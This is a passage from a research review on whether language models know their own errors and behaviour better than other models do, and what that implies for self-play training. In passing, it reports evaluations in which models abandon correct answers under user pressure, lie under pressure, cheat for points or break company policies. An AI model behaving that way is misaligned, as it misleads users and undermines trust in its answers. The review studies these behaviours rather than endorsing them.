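Private information could help a lot on those 200 questions without raising overall accuracy. Suppose a probe on the target's own activations is right on 78% of the agreement cases and 60% of the disagreement cases, while a probe on the outsider's activations is right on 81% and 48%. The target's probe is 12 percentage points better where the models disagree, but the outsider's probe is 3 points better on the much larger agreement group, so both are right on 74.4% of all questions.

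There is also a mathematical reason to look at the disagreement subset. In a standard model of test results, the odds that a solver succeeds are e^(a − d), where a is the solver's ability and d is the question's difficulty. If the target has ability a_T and the outsider has ability a_O, and their errors are otherwise independent, the odds that the target was the one that succeeded, given that exactly one did, are

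e^(a_T − d) / e^(a_O − d) = e^(a_T − a_O).

The difficulty d cancels out, so under this model a predictor that used only shared difficulty would have an AUC of 0.5 on the disagreement subset. Real language models also have different strengths by topic, and an outside probe can learn from the target's record that it is bad at geography, for example. But the advantage from recognizing generally hard questions should mostly disappear.

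### Private information about facts, but not about mathematics

Ashuach and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They took each model's activations at the last token of a question, at every fifth layer, and trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. For each target, they trained one probe on its own activations and others on the other models' activations, always with the target's results as labels. They also tried an embedding model, which turns text into numbers but doesn't answer questions.

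Three of the five datasets tested factual recall: Mintaka, with 4,000 questions, and TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with 10,000 each. HotpotQA normally comes with supporting documents, but the researchers left them out so that the models had to answer from memory. The other two datasets tested mathematics, with 10,000 problems from MATH and 1,000 grade-school problems from GSM1K. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning on the mathematics problems but only 32 tokens on the factual questions.

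On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no general advantage in predicting its errors. On factual questions, a probe on Gemma's activations predicted Gemma's errors better than probes on other models' activations, by about 0.02 in AUC. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors, so its advantage seems to come from better information about questions in general.

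The researchers then tested the same probes on the disagreement subsets alone. They did not retrain the probes on these subsets, where the target fails whenever the outsider succeeds, because a probe trained there could have learned to predict the target's failure by detecting the outsider's success.

On the factual disagreement subsets, the target's own probe did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and every difference was statistically significant. It had no such advantage in mathematics. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks gave the same pattern.

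The researchers put the factual advantage at about 5%, but this is not a gain of five points in accuracy or 0.05 in AUC. It is the share of the outside probe's shortfall from a perfect AUC that the target's own probe makes up:

(own AUC − best outside AUC) / (1 − best outside AUC).

With an outside AUC of 0.50 and an own AUC of 0.534, the result is 0.034/0.50, or 6.8%.

The researchers repeated the analysis with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, both as a target and as a possible outsider. This was a harder test for the smaller models because a larger outsider may represent the questions better. The table gives the difference in AUC, averaged over layers, between the target's own probe and the best probe from another model on the disagreement subsets. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

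| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |

Most of the factual advantages remained, and the 32-billion-parameter model had an advantage on two of the three datasets. But its result is less robust than the paper's text suggests. Using the best single layer instead of the average increased its advantage on HotpotQA to 0.045, which was still significant, but reduced its advantage on TriviaQA to 0.012, which was no longer significant.

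All of these advantages are small. The largest in the table is Gemma's 0.034 on TriviaQA, where the reported figures imply that the outside probe was at chance. Given two questions from the disagreement subset, one that Gemma solved and one that it failed, the probe on Gemma's activations would identify the solved one about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 for the outside probe. The best single layer has a larger advantage, 0.081, but picking the best of several layers tends to exaggerate an effect.

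On factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive somewhere around layers 10 to 15, and grew with depth. Ashuach and colleagues think this is because early layers mostly process the question's wording, which is the same for every model, while later layers reflect whether the model has retrieved the fact from memory. On MATH the difference stayed near zero at every depth, and on GSM1K the outside probes were usually better.

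The GSM1K result deserves little weight because its disagreement subsets have only 142 to 216 questions. MATH is better evidence, with 2,519 to 2,967 questions for each pair of the smaller models. The standard error of an AUC on a subset of that size is about 0.01, so MATH alone can't rule out a very small advantage. But all four differences are slightly negative, which makes an advantage as large as the factual one unlikely.

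Another experiment kept only the names and nouns in the questions. Probes on the target's activations kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH, but fell to chance on GSM1K. Any model may be able to infer from an obscure film's name that a question is hard, but the name may also activate the target's own signal of whether it recognizes the film. A word such as "eigenvalue" in a mathematics problem mainly indicates the topic, which every model can detect.

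### Could the selection itself create the advantage?

Testing only on disagreement cases may unfairly disadvantage the outside probe. During training, this probe can learn to detect signs that the outsider will succeed, because the outsider's success predicts the target's success on most questions. Those signs are misleading on every question in the disagreement subset. The target's own probe could therefore score higher without containing any private information about the target.

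In their appendix, Ashuach and colleagues reply to a related objection, that disagreement cases are unusually hard and may change how the networks represent a question. They argue that this should harm the target's own probe and the outside probes about equally, whereas the outside probes' performance fell much more. This is a fair answer to the objection about difficulty, but not to the one about selection, because the outside probes would also do worse if signs of each outside model's own success misled its probe.

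The null result in mathematics is more helpful. The researchers selected the MATH disagreements and tested the probes in the same way, but found no advantage. Selecting disagreements therefore can't be enough to produce an advantage.

Selection could still have contributed to the factual result. It can mislead the outside probe only if the outsider's activations contain information about the outsider's own success beyond how hard the question looks. If models have that kind of information about facts but not about mathematics, selection would mislead the outside probe only on factual questions. Models would then still have some private information about their factual recall, but the size of the measured advantage would reflect both the target's private information helping its own probe and the outsider's private information harming the outside probe. I think this is the most plausible reading,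 and it makes 5% an uncertain estimate of how much private information a model has about itself.

A cleaner experiment would keep all the questions. One probe would use the outsider's activations, and a second would use both the outsider's and the target's. If the second predicted the target's results better, question selection could not be the reason. Any additional network might help a little, so researchers would also need to check that adding the target's activations helped more than adding a third model's.

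### Models share ignorance more than knowledge

An advantage on factual questions may not extend to every kind of fact. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open-weight models (8 to 120 billion parameters) on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked about each fact in Arabic and in English and sampled eight answers each time. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were correct, and as unknown if fewer than 25% were.

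Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. The researchers measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one. For models from different families, this overlap was 0.75 to 0.91. The same calculation for known facts gave only 0.16 to 0.61.

The contrast is less striking than it looks because large sets overlap a lot by chance. The unknown sets overlapped only 1.1 to 1.6 times as much as independent sets of the same size would, while the known sets overlapped 5 to 12 times as much. In absolute terms, though, one model's results are a much better guide to what another model doesn't know than to what it does. When one model didn't know a fact, the other didn't know it either 76% to 99% of the time. Assuming that the second model knew nothing would have been right 4 to 22 percentage points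 less often.

If a proposer's only goal is to make its solver fail, privileged knowledge is nearly useless on facts like these. Any proposer can ask about an obscure Arabic-language topic, and most solvers will probably get it wrong. Many self-play schemes instead reward problems that the solver gets right some of the time, which are harder to write. The proposer has to ask about uncommon facts that this particular solver answers correctly only some of the time, and another model's knowledge is a poor guide to them. Privileged knowledge could be more useful here, but which facts count as partly known is also less stable. When Aijaz and colleagues repeated the sampling, only 59.6% of the "partly known" labels stayed the same, compared with 98.9% of the "unknown" labels.

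They also trained probes that separated known from unknown facts before the model answered, with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.95. A fact's popularity alone reached at most 0.60. These results alone don't establish self-knowledge, because another model's activations might separate the same facts nearly as well, particularly when almost nobody knows the unknown ones.

### A private signal of consistency

Even when a model has private information, that information may not be about whether its answer is correct. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, 2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, a probe on each model's output reached 0.73.

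The researchers then separated accuracy from consistency. Accuracy was the probability a model gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favored:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the right one. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88.

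On questions similar to the training questions, the trained predictions followed accuracy. On unfamiliar topics they followed consistency more closely, so they were far too high for questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Yax and colleagues compare consistency to a first-person signal, because it comes from the model's own state, and the learned accuracy to a third-person signal, because an outside observer could learn it from the same record of results.

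The distinction between being sure and being correct could partly explain why a model's private information is not always useful for predicting its errors. How sure a model is of an answer is a fact about that model, and it usually helps predict success because capable models are right about most things they are sure of, but it fails for confident mistakes. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a similar problem in four models of up to 14 billion parameters. When a model confidently misjudged an answer, probes trained to detect correctness often matched the model's judgment rather than the truth, in both mathematics and factual recall.

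For self-play, confident mistakes may be the most important ones to find. If a solver makes the same error every time, training on pseudo-labels, as in the system of Chen and colleagues, would reinforce it. A proposer that relied on the consistency of the solver's answers would look for problems on which those answers vary, so it would miss these errors. Another model that makes different errors might be more likely to detect them.

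### What larger models say about themselves

The probe experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show whether larger models have better self-knowledge. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but could examine only the models' outputs. They used six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. For each question, they asked the model to say yes or no to whether it could answer, and separately tested whether it answered correctly.

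The paper's main test compares two models on the same question. If model A predicts it can answer and model B predicts it can't, self-knowledge should make A more likely to succeed than B. The test measures this with a rank correlation that is 1 when differences in confidence always match differences in success and 0 when the two are unrelated. The average was 0.037 on factual questions from SQuAD, 0.072 on MATH and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Among models with similar overall accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

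The exception on MATH came mainly from pairs in which only one model was a reasoning model. The reasoning models often solved the problem first and based their yes or no answer on the attempt. In pairs of two reasoning models, the relationship was not statistically significant. A proposer could also attempt its own draft first, but it would then be learning from a trial run of the solver rather than using privileged knowledge.

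For seven combinations of model and benchmark, Moran and Whiting also asked the model for the same yes-or-no judgment 20 times. They then compared how well the share of yes answers and the average judgment of all the models predicted that model's success. The group average was the better predictor in six cases, and the seventh was almost a tie. For GPT-4o on MATH, the AUCs were 0.742 for the group and 0.630 for the model itself, and for Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD they were 0.750 and 0.622. The comparison favors the group, because averaging over different models removes errors that repeated questions to one model cannot. Still, it shows that a developer could predict GPT-4o's failures better by asking many models than by repeatedly asking GPT-4o.

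These results concern stated confidence, and a model may have information that isn't reflected in its yes-or-no answer. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that counted features of the model's reasoning, such as "maybe" and "wait", predicted success better than the model's own verdict. The small factual signal that Ashuach and colleagues found in activations could therefore also exist in larger models without affecting their answers about themselves.

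Better models may also be easier for other models to predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more when both are wrong. If this trend continues, another model's mistakes will become a better guide to the solver's mistakes, and the solver's privileged knowledge of itself will add less.

### Consequences for mathematics and code

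Most self-play training uses mathematics and code, because a program can check the answers. However, the evidence that a model has privileged knowledge of its own errors is weakest in mathematics. A proposer with the solver's weights has not been shown to predict which mathematics problems the solver will fail any better than another model of similar size does. A different, stronger model might well predict them better.

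Difficulty probes on different models also rank reasoning problems similarly. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), probes on four reasoning models produced rankings with pairwise correlations of at least 0.926, and surface features of the text explained about half of the variation in the probes' readings. Pushing the activations of one model, Qwen, along the difficulty direction didn't change the length of its reasoning. So even a difficulty signal that a probe can read easily may have little influence on what the model does.

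Longer reasoning probably makes privileged knowledge in mathematics even less likely. Many current solvers write far more than the 2,048 tokens that Ashuach and colleagues allowed, and Lugoloobi and colleagues found that longer reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B's success harder to predict in advance.

The evidence on code is thinner. Ashuach and colleagues did not test code. Moran and Whiting found no self-knowledge on scientific programming, but that finding covers only stated confidence. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, a predictor trained on many models' results was better at judging whether Qwen2.5-7B's database queries were correct than one trained only on Qwen2.5-7B's results (an AUC of 0.891 against 0.838). This suggests that much of the difficulty is common to many models, but neither predictor was Qwen2.5-7B itself, so the comparison doesn't test self-prediction.

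Code may be a mixture of the two domains. Choosing a bad algorithm is an error of reasoning, like those in mathematics, while misremembering the arguments of a rarely used library function is an error of recall. The proposer's activations might contain a sign of that gap in recall that another model's would not. If so, sharing weights with the solver would help a proposer find functions the solver doesn't remember, but not problems where it chooses a bad algorithm.

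## Does a model know its own behaviour better than outsiders do, and can training teach it?

Researchers have also tested whether models can predict behaviour other than their own wrong answers, such as which option they will choose or whether they will back down when a user disagrees. The best evidence that a model has information about itself that outsiders lack comes from this work. In October 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models on records of their own behaviour and found that each one predicted itself better than a different model trained on the same records.

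### Training a model to predict itself

The method pairs an ordinary prompt, such as the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", with a question about how the model would respond to it. The question presents the prompt as a hypothetical case and asks for, say, the second character of the model's reply. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Because the question is about a property of the reply, the model can't answer correctly just by continuing the sentence. Other questions are about whether the reply would be an odd or even number, or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models have to answer without writing out any reasoning.

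Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 such examples, then tested it on the same kinds of question from datasets it hadn't seen. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Before training, it did only slightly better than always guessing the most common answer.

This gain alone doesn't show privileged knowledge, so the researchers also trained an outsider on the model's behaviour. They first trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour, then recorded how it behaved and trained GPT-4o on those records. They also repeated the experiment with the two models' roles swapped.

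| Predictor | Target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | 36.6% |

The average of the two differences, calculated as in the own-weights advantage, is ½(16.7 + 12.8), or about 15 percentage points. General skill at predicting cancels out in this average, so it can't explain the result. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after 10,000 examples, at 35.2%. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the study, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

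Training also improved the models' predictions of how often they would give different replies, even though each example contained only the most likely reply. The researchers sampled 20 replies per prompt and compared the actual frequencies with Llama's predictions. Llama's average error fell from 23.0 percentage points before training to 8.7 after, compared with 21.3 for the outsider.

In the experiment most relevant to self-play, where the solver changes every round, the researchers changed a model's behavior after it had learned to predict itself. They trained this model, a GPT-4o, on 1,000 ordinary replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further examples of self-prediction. On new prompts where this changed its behavior, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, so its self-predictions had partly adjusted to the change.

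Predicting its own behaviour may take less self-knowledge than a model seems to need. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to use arbitrary words as the first or second word of its replies to 500 prompts. The model then became better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which it had never seen in training, so training on replies evidently carries over to questions about them. But those questions were about words the model had learned to produce. Binder and colleagues tested new prompts, so a memorized link between prompt and reply can't fully explain their result.

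### Where the advantage disappears

The method failed on long replies, which fits Binder and colleagues' suggestion that the model computes its reply internally and then reads off the property it was asked about. The models couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write or the length of a response, and GPT-4o had trouble predicting even the third word of its own output.

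The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer under pressure, for example when a user asks "Are you sure?". Llama learned to predict this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o learned to predict it about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Training also didn't consistently improve results on a separate benchmark of self-knowledge, except on one task that closely resembled the training.

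*Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that a model that simulates its own reply has privileged access to that reply, but doesn't necessarily have any knowledge of its own states. A proposer could find a weakness either way, so this distinction matters less than how much computation a prediction saves. Binder and colleagues concede that anyone who wants to know what the model would do can run it. A self-play program runs the solver anyway, so predicting a one-word reply saves almost no computation. A prediction would save the most when the solver writes a long solution, but the method failed on long outputs.

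Predicting an error is harder than predicting a reply, because the model also has to know whether the reply is right. Binder and colleagues note that Kadavath and colleagues had trained models about as capable as GPT-3 to predict both their own knowledge and another model's. The results were mixed, but the models generally predicted their own knowledge better. This fits with the small factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues later found in models' activations.

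### Asking about AI systems in general

In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar introduced a simple control for self-prediction. They asked a model how it would behave, then asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If the answer about agents in general predicts the model's behaviour equally well, the model's answer about itself needn't contain any self-knowledge.

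The nine evaluations cover subjects including demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating for points and breaking a company's policies. The twelve entries came from nine models: six small or mid-size ones, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were each run with and without reasoning. Each evaluation is divided into conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user insists on a different one. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, so a model can score well by predicting where a behavior is more common, even if its predicted rates are all too low.

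The table gives the average across all the evaluations and, separately, the results of the one about errors, in which models predicted their accuracy in each subject.

| Source of the prediction | All evaluations | Accuracy by subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description only | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact questions | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| The model about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | +0.28 | +0.40 |
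| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | +0.53 | +0.83 |

Seeing the exact questions helped a lot, but asking the model about itself worked only about as well as asking the general question, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. Other models' answers about themselves did better still, although averaging those answers gives the group an advantage, as it did in Moran and Whiting's comparison.

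Blandfort and Pawar avoid this problem by comparing each model's predictions about itself with every model's actual behavior. On average, the predictions had a correlation of +0.27 with the model's own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior. So a model that described itself was mostly describing AI assistants in general. Llama-3.3-70B is an extreme case. When models predicted its accuracy by subject from a description alone, its own predictions had a correlation of +0.07 with its results, while those of the five other models ranged from +0.29 to +0.50.

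Shared weights also gave no advantage in predicting from a record of past results. The researchers showed six models some of their own measured rates and some of the other five models' rates, and asked them to predict the rest. The average correlation was +0.24 for a model's own record and +0.25 for the others'. A proposer that receives its solver's past results is in a similar position, which suggests that a proposer with different weights could use those results just as well.

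The frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, the difference in correlation was +0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible.

### How much of a model's failure is its own

For some behaviors there is very little private information to have. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share, which is the part of the reliable variation in a model's results that other models' results don't explain:

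model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)².

r is the correlation between a model's results and the average of the other models' results, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the measurement noise. The noise is large because each model answered only 20 questions per subject. If a model's true accuracy in a subject is 80%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 9 percentage points.

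The share was about 0.97 for the evaluation in which models broke a company's policies, but only about 0.04 for accuracy by subject, because subjects that are hard for one model are mostly hard for others. With r at 0.83, a share of 0.04 implies that c is about 0.85. A predictor with complete information about the model, including its peculiarities, would therefore have a correlation of about 0.85 with the measured results, just 0.02 higher than a predictor that used only other models' results.

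Self-prediction reached only +0.43, far below both figures. The models mainly lacked knowledge of which subjects are hard for everyone, and this was available from outside. The other models' average was based on marked answers, whereas self-prediction had only the questions, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.43 isn't a fair measure of who understands the model better. But a developer who wants to know a solver's weakest subjects would learn more from other models' exam results than from asking the solver.

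The limit applies to choosing a subject and may be much looser for choosing a problem. Two models can both score 80% in chemistry and miss different questions. Averaging over 20 questions hides most of these differences, and the pairs of models that Ashuach and colleagues compared differed on about a fifth to a quarter of individual questions. Some of that is luck, but the model-specific share is probably well above 0.04 for single problems, which are what a proposer writes. The estimate also depends on which models are compared, and a model may be unable to report some of the variation specific to it.

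One of Blandfort and Pawar's side experiments suggests how a proposer might benefit from shared weights without any self-knowledge. They showed six models the exact questions and asked each to predict how a named other model would do. The predictions correlated at +0.28 with the predictor's own results, but only +0.21 with those of the model it was asked about. The researchers think that reading a question triggers the model's own attempt to process it, which then influences how hard it judges the question to be for anyone. If so, a proposer that simply tried to write hard problems would lean slightly toward problems that are hard for its own weights.

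This tendency is weak at best. The researchers ran the experiment on the same data they had used to choose their settings. On new data, models' predictions of their own accuracy matched their own results barely better than they matched other models' results (+0.43 against +0.40).

### Rewarding accurate self-prediction

Binder and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples that included the correct answer. Self-play uses reinforcement learning, which might teach different skills. Zeng, Assis and Wang tested this in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (August 2026), using nine kinds of question about a model's behavior. The questions include whether a change to the prompt would change the model's answer, how often its code would use a certain function, and how likely it is to answer correctly.

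Even strong models can be wrong about their own behaviour. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the correct answer, 623, to a grade-school problem. Both also said that adding a short misleading statement would not change their answer. When the researchers added it, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten.

Zeng and colleagues define skill as the model's score at predicting its own behaviour minus the score of a dummy predictor that ignores the question. On most tasks, the dummy always predicts the model's average or most common result. A skill of 0 therefore means that the model predicts its own responses no better than the dummy does. The table shows average skill before and after training on all the tasks together, and skill at estimating the model's own chance of a correct answer.

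| Model | All tasks, before | All tasks, after | Own accuracy, before | Own accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | +0.092 | −0.048 | +0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.108 | +0.120 | −0.028 | −0.003 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.080 | +0.127 | +0.012 | −0.044 |

Average skill rose for all three models, but some of the gain came from learning to give answers in a format that the scoring program could read. Zeng and colleagues attribute only 38% of GPT-OSS-20B's improvement in raw score and 45% of Llama's to better self-prediction, compared with 88% of Qwen's. Nearly all of the final average skill comes from two tasks that have a dummy score of zero: predicting the model's own full output and writing an edit that changes its answer. On the other seven tasks, the trained models' average skill is about zero.

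Training did not teach some tasks well, including predicting errors. Only Llama ended above zero, and GPT-OSS-20B got worse. The models could see the correct answer while estimating their chances, which should have made the task easier. These models are small, but similar in size to many used in self-play research.

Like Binder and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues compared models in both directions. They trained the models on a single task, estimating how often a change to the prompt would change the answer. Except in one pair, they found no consistent advantage for models predicting their own behavior. For example, Qwen could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could.

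| Predictor | Target | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.129 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-8B | 0.067 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.085 |

The two-way average is ½(0.062 + 0.040), or 0.051, so a difference in general ability can't explain the exception. However, the two self-prediction scores equal the paper's averages over all nine tasks for models with this training, so the comparison probably covers the whole benchmark, including the task of predicting one's full output. A model has an advantage in predicting itself on that task because it can just answer the prompt. The exception may therefore have little to do with knowing when an answer will change.

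### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less when we consider which behaviour the model was predicting. Binder and colleagues found that models had a large advantage over outsiders in predicting properties of a reply's first few characters or words, or of a single choice, but no advantage in predicting whether they would change their answer under pressure. Zeng and colleagues mostly found no advantage in predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the answer. A model's privileged knowledge seems to cover little beyond what it is about to write.

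Blandfort and Pawar found the same division within individual models. They repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four newer models, and accuracy on questions about single replies rose sharply, for instance from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. But the trained Llama was no better at stating its general tendencies from a description of the situation (+0.19, compared with +0.18 before). These figures confirm that training improves self-prediction, but not that a model predicts itself better than an outsider can, since they include no second model trained on the same records.

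Blandfort and Pawar's tentative explanation is that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about its next words, and training only has to connect this information to an answer about itself. A tendency, such as giving in to 30% of users who disagree, appears only across many separate replies, so no single forward pass may contain anything to report. This explanation fits the results well, but they have not tested it on activations. If they are right, a solve rate on a hard mathematics problem would be closer to a tendency than to a next word, because it depends on many long, partly random attempts.

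Model size could also matter. GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in 2024, and the later two-way comparisons used models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models have some access to their own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that, about 20% of the time, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could detect and name a concept that a researcher had inserted into their activations. None of these studies repeated the two-way training with a 2026 frontier model, so the 8-billion-parameter results don't rule out an advantage in frontier models. But Binder and colleagues' null result on changing answers came from their large models, so size probably doesn't explain the whole conflict.

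Another possibility is that models predict similar models better, and a model is most similar to itself. If so, a close relative of the solver, such as an earlier checkpoint, might predict it almost as well. A proposer that shares the solver's weights would still have an advantage over a model from another company, but because of similarity rather than access to private information.

Some recent evidence supports Binder and colleagues. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models explained their own answers, and a separate model used the explanations to predict what those models would do in other cases. A model's own explanations helped more than those from models of other families, even stronger ones. Models that reason before answering could have drawn on reasoning that outsiders hadn't seen, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason first. The explanations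 concern answers the model has already given, so they are weaker evidence about whether a proposer can foresee a mistake.

An outsider can also learn a lot by experiment. In *Would this change your answer?*, Claude Opus 4.6 investigated why Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma's answer was that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the parameters had the neutral names a and b. An outsider with access to the solver had traced a specific failure mode to misleading parameter names, at a cost of about one or two dollars per investigation.

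### Training that changes what it predicts

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can change that behaviour, because the same weights produce both the prediction and the behaviour. This problem doesn't arise when an outsider is trained to predict the model. If a developer records how a model behaves and trains it to predict those records, the trained model may behave differently, in which case it has learned to predict how it behaved before training. The developer can record the new behaviour and train again, but this may change the behaviour again. The process settles only at a fixed point, where further training leaves the behaviour unchanged.

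Blandfort and Pawar measured this by training models to predict how often they would answer yes to various kinds of question, then measuring the trained models' behaviour again. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at +0.949 with its old behaviour and +0.851 with its new behaviour, so they partly described how it behaved before training. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama-3.3-70B, whose behaviour changed the most, but their table gives its predictions a higher correlation with its new behaviour (+0.934) than with its old behaviour (+0.736). The effect therefore exists in at least one model, but its usual size is unclear.

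Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. In the evaluation of demographic bias, models predicted themselves better after training, but other models' average behavior also predicted most of them better, because training had made them more typical. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama using Binder and colleagues' method, this increase in typicality accounted for nearly all of the gain on that evaluation. It explains the advantage Binder and colleagues originally found less easily, because their outsider was predicting the same trained model and should have benefited too.

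The drift may be manageable. Zeng and colleagues took most of their training labels from the models' behavior before training, and periodically replacing these labels with fresh ones did not help. They think this is because the training changed the models' behavior only slightly.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found something more surprising. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a certain part of the prompt, such as a hint, and took all the labels from the original model. They also added a penalty for departing from the original model's behavior:

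loss = error in explanations + λ × distance from the original behavior.

The model's behavior still changed slightly during training. Where the trained model behaved differently from the original, its explanations matched its own current behavior 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgments and 63% on refusals, even though its training labels described only the original model. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model better than the trained one.

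This may be because the penalty keeps the labels close enough to the truth for the model to learn the general method of drawing on the computation that produces its answers. Guo and colleagues tested this by copying activations from one prompt to another. Copies that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty.

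Reading a description of itself can shift a model's behaviour, even without training. In *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026), ten models wrote descriptions of themselves, and a fresh copy of each model then read that model's description. On a scale where identical choices score 1, two copies of a model without the description scored 0.979, and reading it lowered the score to 0.918. Unrelated prose of the same length had nearly as large an effect, so the shift is mostly ordinary sensitivity to the prompt. A proposer that read a written account of its solver's weaknesses would still have to allow for this shift, because the solver answers without seeing that account.

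Self-play is meant to change the solver's behavior, so a strong penalty for changing it would defeat its purpose. Guo and colleagues found that explanations also continued to match the model's behavior when other training changed that behavior at the same time, which is closer to what happens when a solver improves. But their tasks concerned the influence of hints and roles, not whether an answer was correct. Self-play has one advantage over all of these experiments because it measures the solver's results every round, so the proposer's feedback need never be more than one round old.

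## Can a model write a question that it will itself get wrong?

Self-play gives a proposer fresh results every round, so it is hard to tell what it could do without them. In August 2025, Ezra and colleagues tested models without offering a reward, in a short follow-up to their difficulty-ranking test. They asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, give the correct answer, and explain why it might fail. Then they asked the model its own question.

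Nearly all the models wrote factual questions and then answered them correctly. A small Llama model wrote a question about the capital of France, with the explanation that it might choose Berlin because of gaps or errors in its training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one about the 2018 recommended value of the gravitational constant, because the answer requires exact digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one about which of several common "berries" is not a true berry, because the word is mostly used loosely in its training data.

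Anyone who knew a little about language models could have written these explanations, which fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models asked about themselves mostly describe AI assistants in general. Claude's explanation also doesn't account for the multiple-choice format, in which the digits appear among the options and the solver only has to recognize them.

There were many questions that the models would get wrong. Ezra and colleagues list published scores of 37% for two small Llama models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 52% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions. A model would have had a good chance of wrongly answering a question drawn at random from the benchmark it was scored on.

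The test is informal, though. Ezra and colleagues describe it in one paragraph of their conclusion, giving a few examples but no count of questions or failures. They don't report trying each question several times or giving it to other models. The result is good evidence that these models were bad at the task when simply asked, but we can't calculate a failure rate from it.

### Why supplying the answer doesn't guarantee success

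None of the models objected that the task is impossible because a model that can supply the answer while writing a question should be able to supply it again later. Ezra and colleagues consider that objection mistaken. They list several questions that would get around it, but only some would be useful in self-play. Two that wouldn't be are "At what time was this question generated?" and a question asking for the original order of a list the model has shuffled. These aren't valid problems, because no solver has a way to find the answer.

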